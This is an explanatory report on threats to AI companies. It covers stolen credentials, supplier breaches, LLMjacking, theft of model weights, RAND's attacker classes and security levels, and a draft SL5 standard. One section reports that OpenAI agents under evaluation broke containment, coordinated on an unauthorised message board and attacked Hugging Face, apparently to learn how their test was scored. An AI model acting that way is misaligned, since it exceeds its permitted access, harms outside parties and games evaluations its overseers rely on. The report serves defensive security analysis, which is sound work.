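# Cyber-attacks, sabotage and insider misconduct against AI companies, compared with natural and geopolitical hazards

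## What an AI company depends on and what can harm it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to artificial intelligence (AI) models, large computer systems that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks for people and businesses. These companies depend on data centres full of specialised chips, the power lines and cables that feed them, software from many other firms, valuable secret files, and the staff who run it all. Criminals, spies, disgruntled employees and people with a political grievance can attack any of these. Wars, export bans, floods, fires and ordinary mistakes can also put them out of action. The stakes are growing. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025), a study for the think tank New America, cites a prediction that worldwide demand for data centres will triple by 2030, with AI accounting for nearly 70 per cent of that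 demand.

### The path of a request

When someone types a question into an AI app on a phone, the phone encrypts the text and sends it through a mobile mast or home router, then over one or more internet carriers' networks, to an address that the AI company controls. This requires working carrier cables and switches, as well as the domain name system, which turns a company's name into a numerical address. The company's servers then check who is asking. A person logs in to an account, while a business that has built the model into its own product sends a secret key with each request. Paying customers cannot get in if the login system fails, and a thief who copies a key can use the service.

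Customers may be able to reach an AI company's models by several routes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), an engineering account of faults in the company's Claude models, lists three: Anthropic's own interface, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Bedrock and Vertex AI belong to cloud companies, which rent out computing power and offer Claude to their own customers. Having several routes can limit the effect of a fault. One fault in August 2025 garbled answers on Anthropic's own interface but did not affect either cloud platform.

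The request now reaches a cloud region, an area where a cloud company clusters its data centres. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides each region into at least three availability zones. According to AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones*, each zone consists of one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and physical security, and all the zones in a region lie within 100 kilometres of each other. AWS's *Availability Zones* explains that the sites must be far enough apart to prevent correlated failures, in which several supposedly independent parts fail from one cause, but close enough to keep copies of the same data in step with a delay of under 10 milliseconds. AWS also keeps generators and cooling equipment separate and updates each zone's software at a different time, so that a bad update does not reach every zone at once. A customer benefits from this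 separation only if it builds its service to run in more than one zone. If a company keeps all the chips for a model at a single site, the other zones do not protect that model from a failure there.

Inside the data centre, routing software picks a group of servers to run the model. Anthropic keeps separate groups for short and long conversations, and a follow-up question usually goes to the same servers as the question before it. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it has learned, and whoever holds the file of weights can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), puts the weights of the most advanced models at terabytes, or thousands of gigabytes. Anthropic's models are too large for any single chip, so the company splits each one across tens of chips or more. It uses Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's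 tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips.

The chips together calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), pick one at random according to those probabilities, add it to the text and repeat. RAND estimates about four tokens for every three words, so a 300-word answer takes about 400 rounds. Throughout, the chips, the links between them, the software that coordinates them and the building's power and cooling must all keep working. Lee notes that graphics processors can use much more electricity than ordinary processors and give off more heat. A power cut stops them at once unless batteries and generators take over, and a cooling failure soon forces operators to switch them off.

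The answer then travels back to the phone over the same networks. The service also needs staff and would not last long without them. Engineers replace broken parts, watch for faults and constantly change the live system. Anthropic's account, for example, covers changes on 25, 26 and 29 August 2025. For this work, engineers need their own credentials, which give access to far more than any customer's key does.

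### Training a model

A company has to train a model before it can answer anything. Thousands of chips process a huge body of text, often for weeks or months, and gradually adjust the model's weights. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both of which newer models have since overtaken.

Training needs the same power, cooling, chips, network and storage as answering requests, but no user is waiting for the result, so companies have more freedom over where to do it. In April 2024, according to Lee, about half of the more than 2,500 data centres in the United States were in Northern Virginia, Northern California and Dallas, where they could respond quickly to users. Companies are now building training centres in more remote places in Indiana, Iowa and Wyoming, nearer to power plants.

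A training run can resume after an interruption. Engineers regularly save a copy of the partly trained weights, called a checkpoint, and after a power cut or hardware fault they restart from the latest one. They lose the work done since then. If they save every two hours and the fault comes at a random moment, they lose an average of one hour of work on every chip in the run, plus the time it takes to find the fault and restart. If the checkpoints were lost too, the run would have to start from the beginning. A hidden change to the training data or code could also waste more work than a power cut, because the run might continue for weeks before anyone noticed.

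### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists distinguish three kinds of harm. A loss of confidentiality means that someone obtains a secret, such as a model's weights, a research method or customers' conversations. A loss of integrity means that someone or something alters a system or its data so that the system no longer does what it should. A loss of availability means that the service stops or becomes too slow to use.

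Leaked weights are a clear example of lost confidentiality. By 2024, the weights of a leading model had leaked at least once and perhaps twice, according to RAND, which cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. After a leak, the company still has its own copy and its service runs as before, but it cannot recall the other copies.

Faults at Anthropic in 2025 show that integrity can fail without an attack. On 25 August the company installed a faulty setting on its TPU servers. Some people who asked questions in English then got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and others got computer code with obvious errors. Engineers withdrew the setting on 2 September. A separate routing fault began on 5 August, affecting about 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. After a routine change, it grew to affect 16 per cent of them in the worst hour. Anthropic's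 usual tests missed the decline in quality, partly because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read to find the cause. The same limits might help an attacker who corrupted answers only slightly.

Loss of availability is much easier to notice. In 2021, network device failures in an AWS region on the American east coast caused a five-hour outage that cost Amazon $34 million in revenue, according to Lee. Unlike the harm from a stolen file, this kind of harm largely ends when service is restored.

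Some incidents do more than one kind of harm. In 2024 criminals attacked Bender, a German supplier of power equipment for data centres, with ransomware, which is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Lee reports that the attackers also gained access to account and banking data, so the company faced both a disruption and a breach of confidentiality.

### Sorting the causes

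The same harm can have very different causes. For example, an excavator, a saboteur or a navy can cut a fibre-optic cable. The precautions a company can take depend on the cause.

Deliberate threats are harms that a person or group intends to cause a provider, its staff or its suppliers. They include break-ins, theft, floods of bogus traffic, arson, and misconduct by insiders, meaning employees, contractors or suppliers' staff who misuse their authorised access. Geopolitical hazards come from war, embargoes, export controls or pressure by a state, and a company can do little to prevent them. The third category, natural hazards and accidents, covers storms, earthquakes, worn-out equipment and human error, including Anthropic's faulty setting.

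Some cases could fit more than one family. A missile strike is deliberate, but it belongs with the geopolitical hazards because its likelihood depends on whether there is a war and hardly at all on the company's conduct. Better cybersecurity would not have prevented the strikes on data centres in 2026. State-run hacking belongs with the cyber-attacks because a government's hackers and a criminal gang may use the same stolen password, the same defences may stop both, and the victim often cannot tell at first which one it faces. Lee instead treats geopolitics as a separate security layer that also includes state-sponsored theft of training data. That makes sense for advice on national policy, where the sponsor matters, but it is less useful for estimating how likely a break-in is.

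Insider misconduct differs from an accident in intent. Deleting a database is sabotage if an engineer does it out of anger rather than by mistake. The database is gone in either case, and investigators may need some time to establish which it was.

These distinctions matter particularly for availability zones. AWS's list of shared events that its zones should withstand includes disruption of power or water, cut fibre, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods, but not attack or war. Placing sites many kilometres apart protects against a tornado because it will rarely reach two of them. Attackers can travel to both, and may not need to if they have stolen an administrator's password. Unlike a storm, they also choose their targets and respond to defences, trying another way in when the first one fails.

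### How capable attackers are

Adversaries differ enormously in their means, and a defence that stops a teenager may not delay an intelligence agency for long. RAND therefore sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, in consultation with experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. As *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) summarises them, the classes rest on headcount, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. A later RAND study, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduces the definitions from 2024:

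| Class | Comparable team | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
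| OC4 | 100 people with cyber, intelligence and physical skills | One year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The classes describe operations, so one group can appear in several rows. Each class includes the abilities of those below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit each leading cyber power with the capacity for more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations qualify as OC5. RAND also pairs each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, which is a set of protective measures meant to withstand it. The budgets leave out much of what a state brings to an attack. RAND points out that a state can reuse tools and infrastructure it has already built, so one more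 operation costs much less than developing the full capability.

Insiders fit the scale badly because a researcher with a grudge may have no budget or hacking skill, but already has the access that an outside team would spend months trying to gain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that RAND put insiders in OC3 because a robust defence against them takes about as much investment as one against a criminal syndicate, although the two defences only partly overlap. The label therefore reflects the investment needed for protection rather than the insider's ability.

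RAND designed its attacker classes for the theft of weights and did not study integrity or availability. Stopping a service may take far fewer resources than stealing its best-guarded file, since arson, for example, does not require ten professionals. The experts RAND consulted also agreed more closely about what attackers up to OC3 can do than about OC4 and OC5. Many of those with a national security background said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of public incidents will understate such attacks.

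The headcounts may also be out of date. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a set of hacking exercises that people with no expertise can now solve in under an hour, provided they can install Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to the paper, it is reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they cannot already. A well-defended company is harder to hack than these exercises, but the skill needed for an attack is fairly clearly falling, and an attack that took a skilled professional in 2024 may no longer take one.

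However, more capacity does not necessarily mean more damage. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting strategic effects because attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations and to assemble enough experts to run sophisticated ones at scale. AI agents could ease the shortage of experts, but it is much less certain that they would make the effects easier to predict.

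## Break-ins through stolen credentials and suppliers

Attackers need a foothold, or first point of entry, before they can steal or damage anything inside an AI company. They may get one through a stolen credential (a password, key or token used to prove identity), a software flaw or a supplier's existing access. RAND lists many other routes to a company's model weights, and a gang or government can also bribe or plant an employee. But stolen credentials and suppliers played a large part in a wave of break-ins in the autumn of 2026.

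At least nine companies that host or run AI software for developers disclosed security incidents in October, according to *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), a study for the security company Wiz. Fireworks AI, Zeabur and Lightning AI traced their incidents to credentials that attackers had obtained, and Zeabur is closing down because of its incident. Railway blamed a weakness in the systems that build its software, and Warp pointed to an outside supplier. The number of affected companies has since grown to 15, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. All the early public accounts describe attackers searching for stored keys, especially keys to AI models. However, Wiz found no flaw common to all the cases and too little evidence to blame one group, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas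 de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

### How an intrusion proceeds

After breaking in, attackers usually try to widen their access to reach something worth stealing or misusing. At Railway, which hosts applications for other companies, this took about a day. According to iTnews, the attacker used a previously unknown software flaw on 20 October to take a credential from Railway's build systems. Railway had meant the credential for a few narrow tasks, but another internal system accepted it for much more, which let the attacker copy Railway's source code. Using the code, the attacker found a configuration mistake that led to a machine able to decrypt customers' stored secrets. Railway evicted the intruder on 21 October. By then the attacker had decrypted secrets from as many as 100,000 customer workspaces, and the misuse of stolen AI keys came to an estimated $740,000.

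The foothold is often the hardest stage to notice, because a thief using a valid key looks much like its owner. One group collected keys from public code repositories and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). The address a request comes from can still reveal the thief. Read and McCarthy tracked two business customers' keys that attackers had taken from one of the October platforms. Before the theft, the platform's servers had used these keys heavily. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested both keys from a residential internet address. This test would have failed if the customers had restricted the keys to the platform's servers.

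Attackers who want wider access must search for it, which leaves more traces. In cases that Google investigated, they searched code repositories and databases for further credentials and created accounts, including one disguised as an internal billing tool. A security team can watch for new accounts and unusual searches, but it may not have long to react. In one campaign, an attacker used a group of AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The agents solved technical problems and changed their internet addresses without human help. Other intrusions last much longer. Read and McCarthy date the incident at Brev, a platform owned by the chipmaker Nvidia, from 4 to 20 October.

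Theft and misuse are easier to see, although some of the damage is done by the time they are visible. After the first test, attackers sent only 14 to 120 requests a day through one of the two keys that Read and McCarthy followed, probably to check that it still worked. On the fourth day they began sending about 800,000 requests over 30 hours, or roughly seven a second, until the customer dealt with the key. Replacing it during the quiet days would have prevented almost all the cost. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) points out that a company that does not monitor its usage may learn of the theft only when the invoice arrives.

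### The Fireworks AI breaches

Fireworks AI runs openly available AI models for more than 10,000 customers, so they do not need their own chips. Investors valued the company at $17.5 billion in July 2026, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026). On 6 October, Fireworks found that an outsider was using its internal credentials. The intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs, which customers run to test models. Some customers had stored keys and tokens there. As of mid-November, Fireworks had not explained how the intruder got the credentials, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026).

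A second break-in followed less than three weeks later through a different company. On 23 October, an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines had a security incident. The next day, the intruder reached those machines through the provider and ran a computing job that Fireworks had not approved, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). Replacing the credentials stolen in early October would probably not have closed this route, since it began with a failure at the cloud provider.

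In its first bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence that intruders had accessed customers' models, datasets or training data, or the questions and answers passing through its service. It then hired Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security investigations team, and published a longer list of affected data on 9 November. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the intruders obtained billing information, invoices and payment histories, and that for a limited number of accounts they also accessed secrets, datasets and unfinished model weights. Fireworks said it did not store payment card numbers. An article carried by Claims Journal cites a person familiar with the second breach, who said it involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. The first bulletin may have accurately reflected what investigators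 knew at the time, but customers who relied on it would have underestimated their exposure for a month.

The unfinished weights came from customers' accounts and were not a leading developer's flagship model. Fireworks linked the early October intrusion to a criminal group that makes money by selling stolen access to models, and the group may have come across the weights while looking for keys. Fireworks said nothing about who was behind the second breach. It revoked credentials, isolated affected systems and reported the matter to the police. The breach of confidentiality also disrupted service, because Fireworks temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading their own datasets.

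### How the damage spread to customers

Uber had built a cloud storage area for Fireworks and put driver's licence data in it. According to David, who worked from Uber's legal notice, the attacker read this data on 7 October using Fireworks' valid credentials, and Uber's alerts did not go off. Fireworks had found the misuse and begun to contain it the day before, but it did not tell Uber until 9 October. Uber then cut the connection. An immediate warning might have prevented the loss. The Russian business publication Инк reports that Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers about the theft of their names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers.

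Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, also had to wait to learn what had leaked. When Fireworks first contacted it on 2 November, Notion's developers believed that the incident affected only artificial test data, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next morning. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might have leaked, and on 9 November Notion began telling affected customers. Attackers had obtained transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI assistant from fewer than 1 per cent of workspaces. Most transcripts did not include the user's name, but they did include whatever the user had typed, which could include passwords or keys.

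Fireworks has said that by default it does not retain the questions and answers that pass through its service, and that it has no evidence of a leak from that traffic. That policy did not protect the stolen Notion transcripts, which related to Insights, a feature for which Notion had also used Fireworks to sort conversations by subject. A customer therefore needs to know what a supplier stores for any purpose, including analysis and testing.

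An attacker used an exposed key to begin an attack on users of Cursor, a SpaceX-owned maker of programming tools. Cursor had issued the key, which gave read-only access, so that Fireworks could read files in a shared storage area. The files were records of sessions with Cursor's programming agent, mostly from 2025, and a few contained credentials that nobody had removed. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that these credentials opened some of the online tools Cursor's staff used, where the attacker found archived code, some support data and more credentials. On 29 October the attacker used one of the newly found credentials to place a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, from which programmers download add-ons.

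The tampered extension stayed up for about 11 hours. It tried to collect information about each computer and give the attacker remote access, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. Cursor believes an essential step, which required administrator rights, would have failed on most machines for that reason. The company put the number of affected users at no more than 5,000 in its *Security notice*. It removed the extension, then shut down and rebuilt the marketplace. Cursor detected and blocked the last malicious activity on 1 November. There was no report of a break-in at Anthropic, although the attacker used its product's name to reach the victims.

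Cursor did not confirm the link to Fireworks until mid-November, about two weeks after the attack. Alex Stamos, the security chief at another AI company, Cognition, had already suggested it on a podcast but called his account preliminary. David notes that Uber, Notion and Cursor each traced their losses to Fireworks, but that no public statement confirms a single intrusion behind all three.

Secrets in ordinary text also made an earlier supplier breach worse. In August 2025, attackers stole credentials belonging to Drift, a chatbot made by Salesloft, and used them to copy customer support records from hundreds of companies. They copied the text of support cases from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, between 12 and 17 August, and Cloudflare learned of it on 23 August (Cloudflare, 2025). Its staff found 104 keys to Cloudflare's own services in the stolen text. They saw no suspicious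 use of these keys but replaced them all.

### The market for stolen model access

LLMjacking means stealing access to AI models or computing power to use or resell it at the victim's expense. LLM stands for large language model, the type of AI model behind services such as ChatGPT. Researchers at the security company Sysdig coined the term in May 2024. Some early thieves wanted free use for themselves, while others sold access to people banned by AI companies or living in sanctioned countries. By that September, a victim could be charged more than $100,000 a day, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024).

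Google and its incident-response business, Mandiant, have since worked on several real cases. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November 2026, presents their findings. According to the figures Greig quotes from it, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and totalled $1 million at some organisations before the attackers lost access. The victims were organisations in finance, retail, technology and transport in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region.

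These figures probably describe unusually bad cases, since companies tend to call in Mandiant when the damage is serious. Individual users of OpenCode, another of the October victims, reported bills of hundreds or thousands of dollars on social media, though nobody has independently verified them. The daily maximum has also changed little since Sysdig's estimate in 2024. The clearest change is that the thefts are more frequent and better organised. According to Infor.pl, Jamie Collier, an adviser in Google's threat intelligence group, told journalists that his team had seen only a few cases at the start of 2026 but now saw a real ecosystem. Average prices for AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled during the year.

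Some criminals now specialise in breaking into companies, while others run what Google calls LLM mixers, which pool stolen keys and sell subscriptions. One mixer, Jet Night, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google thinks Jet Night can profit at this price only by using stolen keys. The service has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the thefts and revoked their keys. It therefore needs a steady supply of new ones, which gives other criminals a reason to keep breaking in.

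The victim's loss can be much larger than the criminal's gain. Help Net Security reports that an attacker supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left one organisation with nearly $1 million in charges. Jet Night would need to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 each to take in $1 million. A thief who pays nothing for computing power can profit even by selling it for a small fraction of its price.

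The number of requests made with a stolen key does not reliably indicate the size of the bill. Charges averaged nearly $2 a request in the Jet Night case, but only about six cents in the two cases that Wiz followed, where attackers made more than 1.7 million successful requests in total and ran up over $100,000 in charges at list prices. AI companies charge by the token and charge more for their best models, so the difference probably comes from longer texts and more expensive models. A spending limit would therefore protect a customer better than a limit on the number of requests. A restricted key can still be useful to thieves. One of the two keys that Wiz followed was restricted, but it appeared in what looked like a resale pool a week after the theft, and a single address then made about 1.7 million requests with it in 13 hours.

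Some buyers may want the models' answers for distillation, which means training one model on the output of a better one. OpenCode and CommandCode attributed their break-ins to distillation attempts. Railway suspects that thieves sold its customers' keys for this purpose but has not established who ran the resale services.

Other companies sometimes cover the charges run up on a stolen key. After the Railway break-in, Amazon and Google began refunding customers under their fraud policies, and OpenAI was reviewing claims one by one. OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, kept to its no-refund rule, and Anthropic was still in talks when Railway published its account. Railway promised to cover whatever the others did not. A company that refunds stolen use has already spent electricity and chip time on it, so AI providers can lose money through LLMjacking even when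 their own systems are secure. Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking, the older practice of using victims' computers to produce cryptocurrency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

### Analytics, software and training data

Suppliers with no part in running a model can still expose data about an AI company's customers. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used the website where developers manage their access to its models. On 9 November 2025 Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had entered its systems and copied a dataset. The dataset contained names, email addresses, approximate locations and details of browsers and operating systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for 'swift move' in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*. It did not include passwords, payment details or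 identity documents. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began a wider review of its suppliers.

OpenAI told the public about the breach on 26 November, 17 days after Mixpanel discovered it. At first it described the people affected as users of its developer service. On 19 December it added a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent in support requests or logged in to the developer website (*What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident*, 2025). OpenAI said it had notified all these ChatGPT users at the same time as the others. The stolen details were not very sensitive, but a criminal could use them to write a convincing fake message from OpenAI and obtain a password.

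Attackers have a more direct route through the software library LiteLLM. Companies use it to send requests to many AI models through one gateway, which may hold keys to all of them. In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of it on the public index from which programmers install Python software. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data, said afterwards that the attack had affected it. Mercor's customers were not the first target and could have had excellent security themselves, but they had entrusted work to a company that depended on the library.

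LiteLLM has also had problems unrelated to the malicious versions. In one of Google's LLMjacking cases, an attacker exploited a flaw in a LiteLLM gateway. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that Wiz checked 3,074 publicly accessible gateways and found that 294 accepted the example administrator key, which their operators had never replaced. In Wiz's tests, this exposed keys to AI models and made it possible to access cloud accounts. A company can fix this mistake in minutes, but it has little chance of spotting a malicious update from a source it normally trusts.

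### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public, announced an intrusion into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the whole attack, and that the company used AI to detect and analyse it. AI agents are programs in which a model chooses and takes a series of actions with little or no human direction. The agents gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered any public models or datasets.

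The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking skills. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that the agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, examined their behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, not stealing the answers.

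The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check what the agents had done on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks and whether they had affected anyone else, according to *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026). The research organisations METR and Redwood Research assessed the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

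No person is known to have intended this attack, so it was not a deliberate threat in the usual sense. But the agents chose a target and worked together to get in, which made it different from a power cut or a faulty setting. Hugging Face had to respond as it would to a criminal gang, but several ways of deterring criminals would have been useless. Making stolen data harder to sell would not have deterred the agents, because they were not trying to make money, and they could not fear prison.

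The number of such attacks probably depends on how often AI companies test powerful agents and how well they contain them. Records of past crime are little help in estimating either. RAND's attacker classes are also of limited use here because they assume human teams. One company's test produced a large coordinated attack without anyone recruiting a team, though 700 agents are not equivalent to 700 professionals.

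OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face, wanted to stop them and was willing to help, an advantage that crime victims rarely have. But OpenAI identified the agents as its own only a week after the attack ended, and four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

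## Theft of model weights, research secrets and model behaviour

Most of the intruders of October 2026 seem to have wanted keys that they could use or sell. A more ambitious attacker could copy a company's model. The service would keep running, but the theft might cost an AI company more than any other deliberate act against it, because the copy is permanent and the company might not notice the theft for months.

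Thieves may want a model's weights, which give them the finished model, or research secrets, such as a more efficient training method, to use in their own models. They can also copy a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation, which doesn't require breaking into the company's systems.

Weights attract thieves because they contain the results of everything the owner spent on chips, data and research. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights file needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the arrangement of its calculations, to run the model. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the file. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a 300-word answer costs under a fifth of a cent, while training the model cost tens of millions of dollars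 or more.

The thief also escapes the owner's safeguards. An AI company can refuse dangerous requests, look for suspicious use and ban users, but not when a copy of its model is running on someone else's chips. If the thief used the model for cyber-attacks, much of the damage would fall on other people and would never appear in the company's financial accounts. The company's own loss is harder to estimate. A rival could sell the same service without having paid for the training, but a stolen model soon becomes outdated because developers often replace their best models within months.

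### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

RAND's 2024 study describes 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, in nine categories. Fifteen are more or less conventional hacking, such as exploiting software flaws or stealing passwords. Twelve involve physical access or people, and range from bribing an employee to seizing the site by military force. The other eleven involve going through suppliers, eavesdropping on or otherwise getting into closed networks, or exploiting weaknesses particular to AI. Some methods are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

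Strong protection against one route of theft does little to prevent theft by another. A company with excellent software security may still lose its weights through a second, badly protected copy. Suppliers such as Fireworks AI can also hold copies, and intruders there reached unfinished weights in customers' accounts.

RAND then estimated how feasible each route was for each of its five attacker classes, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score roughly represents the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND counted an operation as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remained, so a high score does not mean the attacker would probably get the weights.

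These scores are expert judgements. RAND interviewed 32 experts, and most of those who commented on the scores did so for only a minority of the routes. RAND describes the published figures as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed much more about spying, physical break-ins and attacks through suppliers. Most thought the feasibility of the AI-specific routes was very uncertain.

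Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for every class up to OC3, which includes criminal syndicates, but scored higher for OC4 or OC5, the classes for state operations. A company could probably ignore these eight unless it worries about intelligence agencies.

A low score is not very reassuring if many attackers try. If 20 operations each have an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. In practice the chances are not independent, since a company may fix a weakness after the first attempt, or the same defence may stop all 20 attackers.

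The scores also date from 2024, and AI has since made some of the work faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one case in which criminals using Claude went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. If so, some routes that RAND's experts thought only states could use may now be open to smaller groups.

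### The five security levels

Each of RAND's security levels includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | None specified |
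| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by more than one person for sensitive actions | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard state operations (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of the weights even while in use | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations of the strongest states (OC5) | A completely isolated network except for models serving customers, supervised access for everyone | Eight |

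SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. A company could therefore follow good industry practice and still have little protection against its own staff. RAND's claims also become more cautious at higher levels. It says an SL1 system can "likely" stop amateurs, but only that someone could plausibly claim an SL5 system would stop most top-priority state operations.

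The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, but others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable. A company therefore cannot use RAND's levels to be sure it is safe from a foreign intelligence agency, though it can use them to see which basic measures it lacks.

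RAND believed that many organisations had already adopted many of the measures, especially those at the lower levels. But in 2024 it wrote that no one could yet achieve SL5, partly because some of the equipment did not exist, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to close this gap. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Its acknowledged contributors include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, although this does not mean that they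 or their companies endorse it.

The draft assumes an attacker in OC5, RAND's highest class. It is meant mainly for a company whose AI is close to doing all of the company's research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a model would be worth more for its research inside the company than for the answers the company sells, so other states would have a strong reason to steal it or stop the work. Unlike RAND's 2024 study, the draft therefore aims to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality.

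The company would put its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in smaller "weight enclaves" within it, each in a single building, where only approved and digitally signed software could run. A physical limit on each enclave's connection would restrict how much data could leave, so that a thief could not remove the weights even if every other defence failed. If the limit were ten gigabytes a day, copying a two-terabyte model would take 200 days, but the connection could still carry about five million 300-word answers daily. RAND's experts had disagreed about this kind of limit. Some thought it was extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought it was ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

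The buildings would follow parts of the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, including shielding against stray radio signals that could leak information. The company would divide staff into five levels of sensitivity. Only staff at the top level could enter the protected areas without an escort, and they could not work there alone. The chips would have to keep the weights encrypted until the moment of use. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and that chipmakers generally do not design for attackers with physical access to the hardware. Chips take years to develop, so a company that wants better protection in 2029 has to ask its supplier well in advance.

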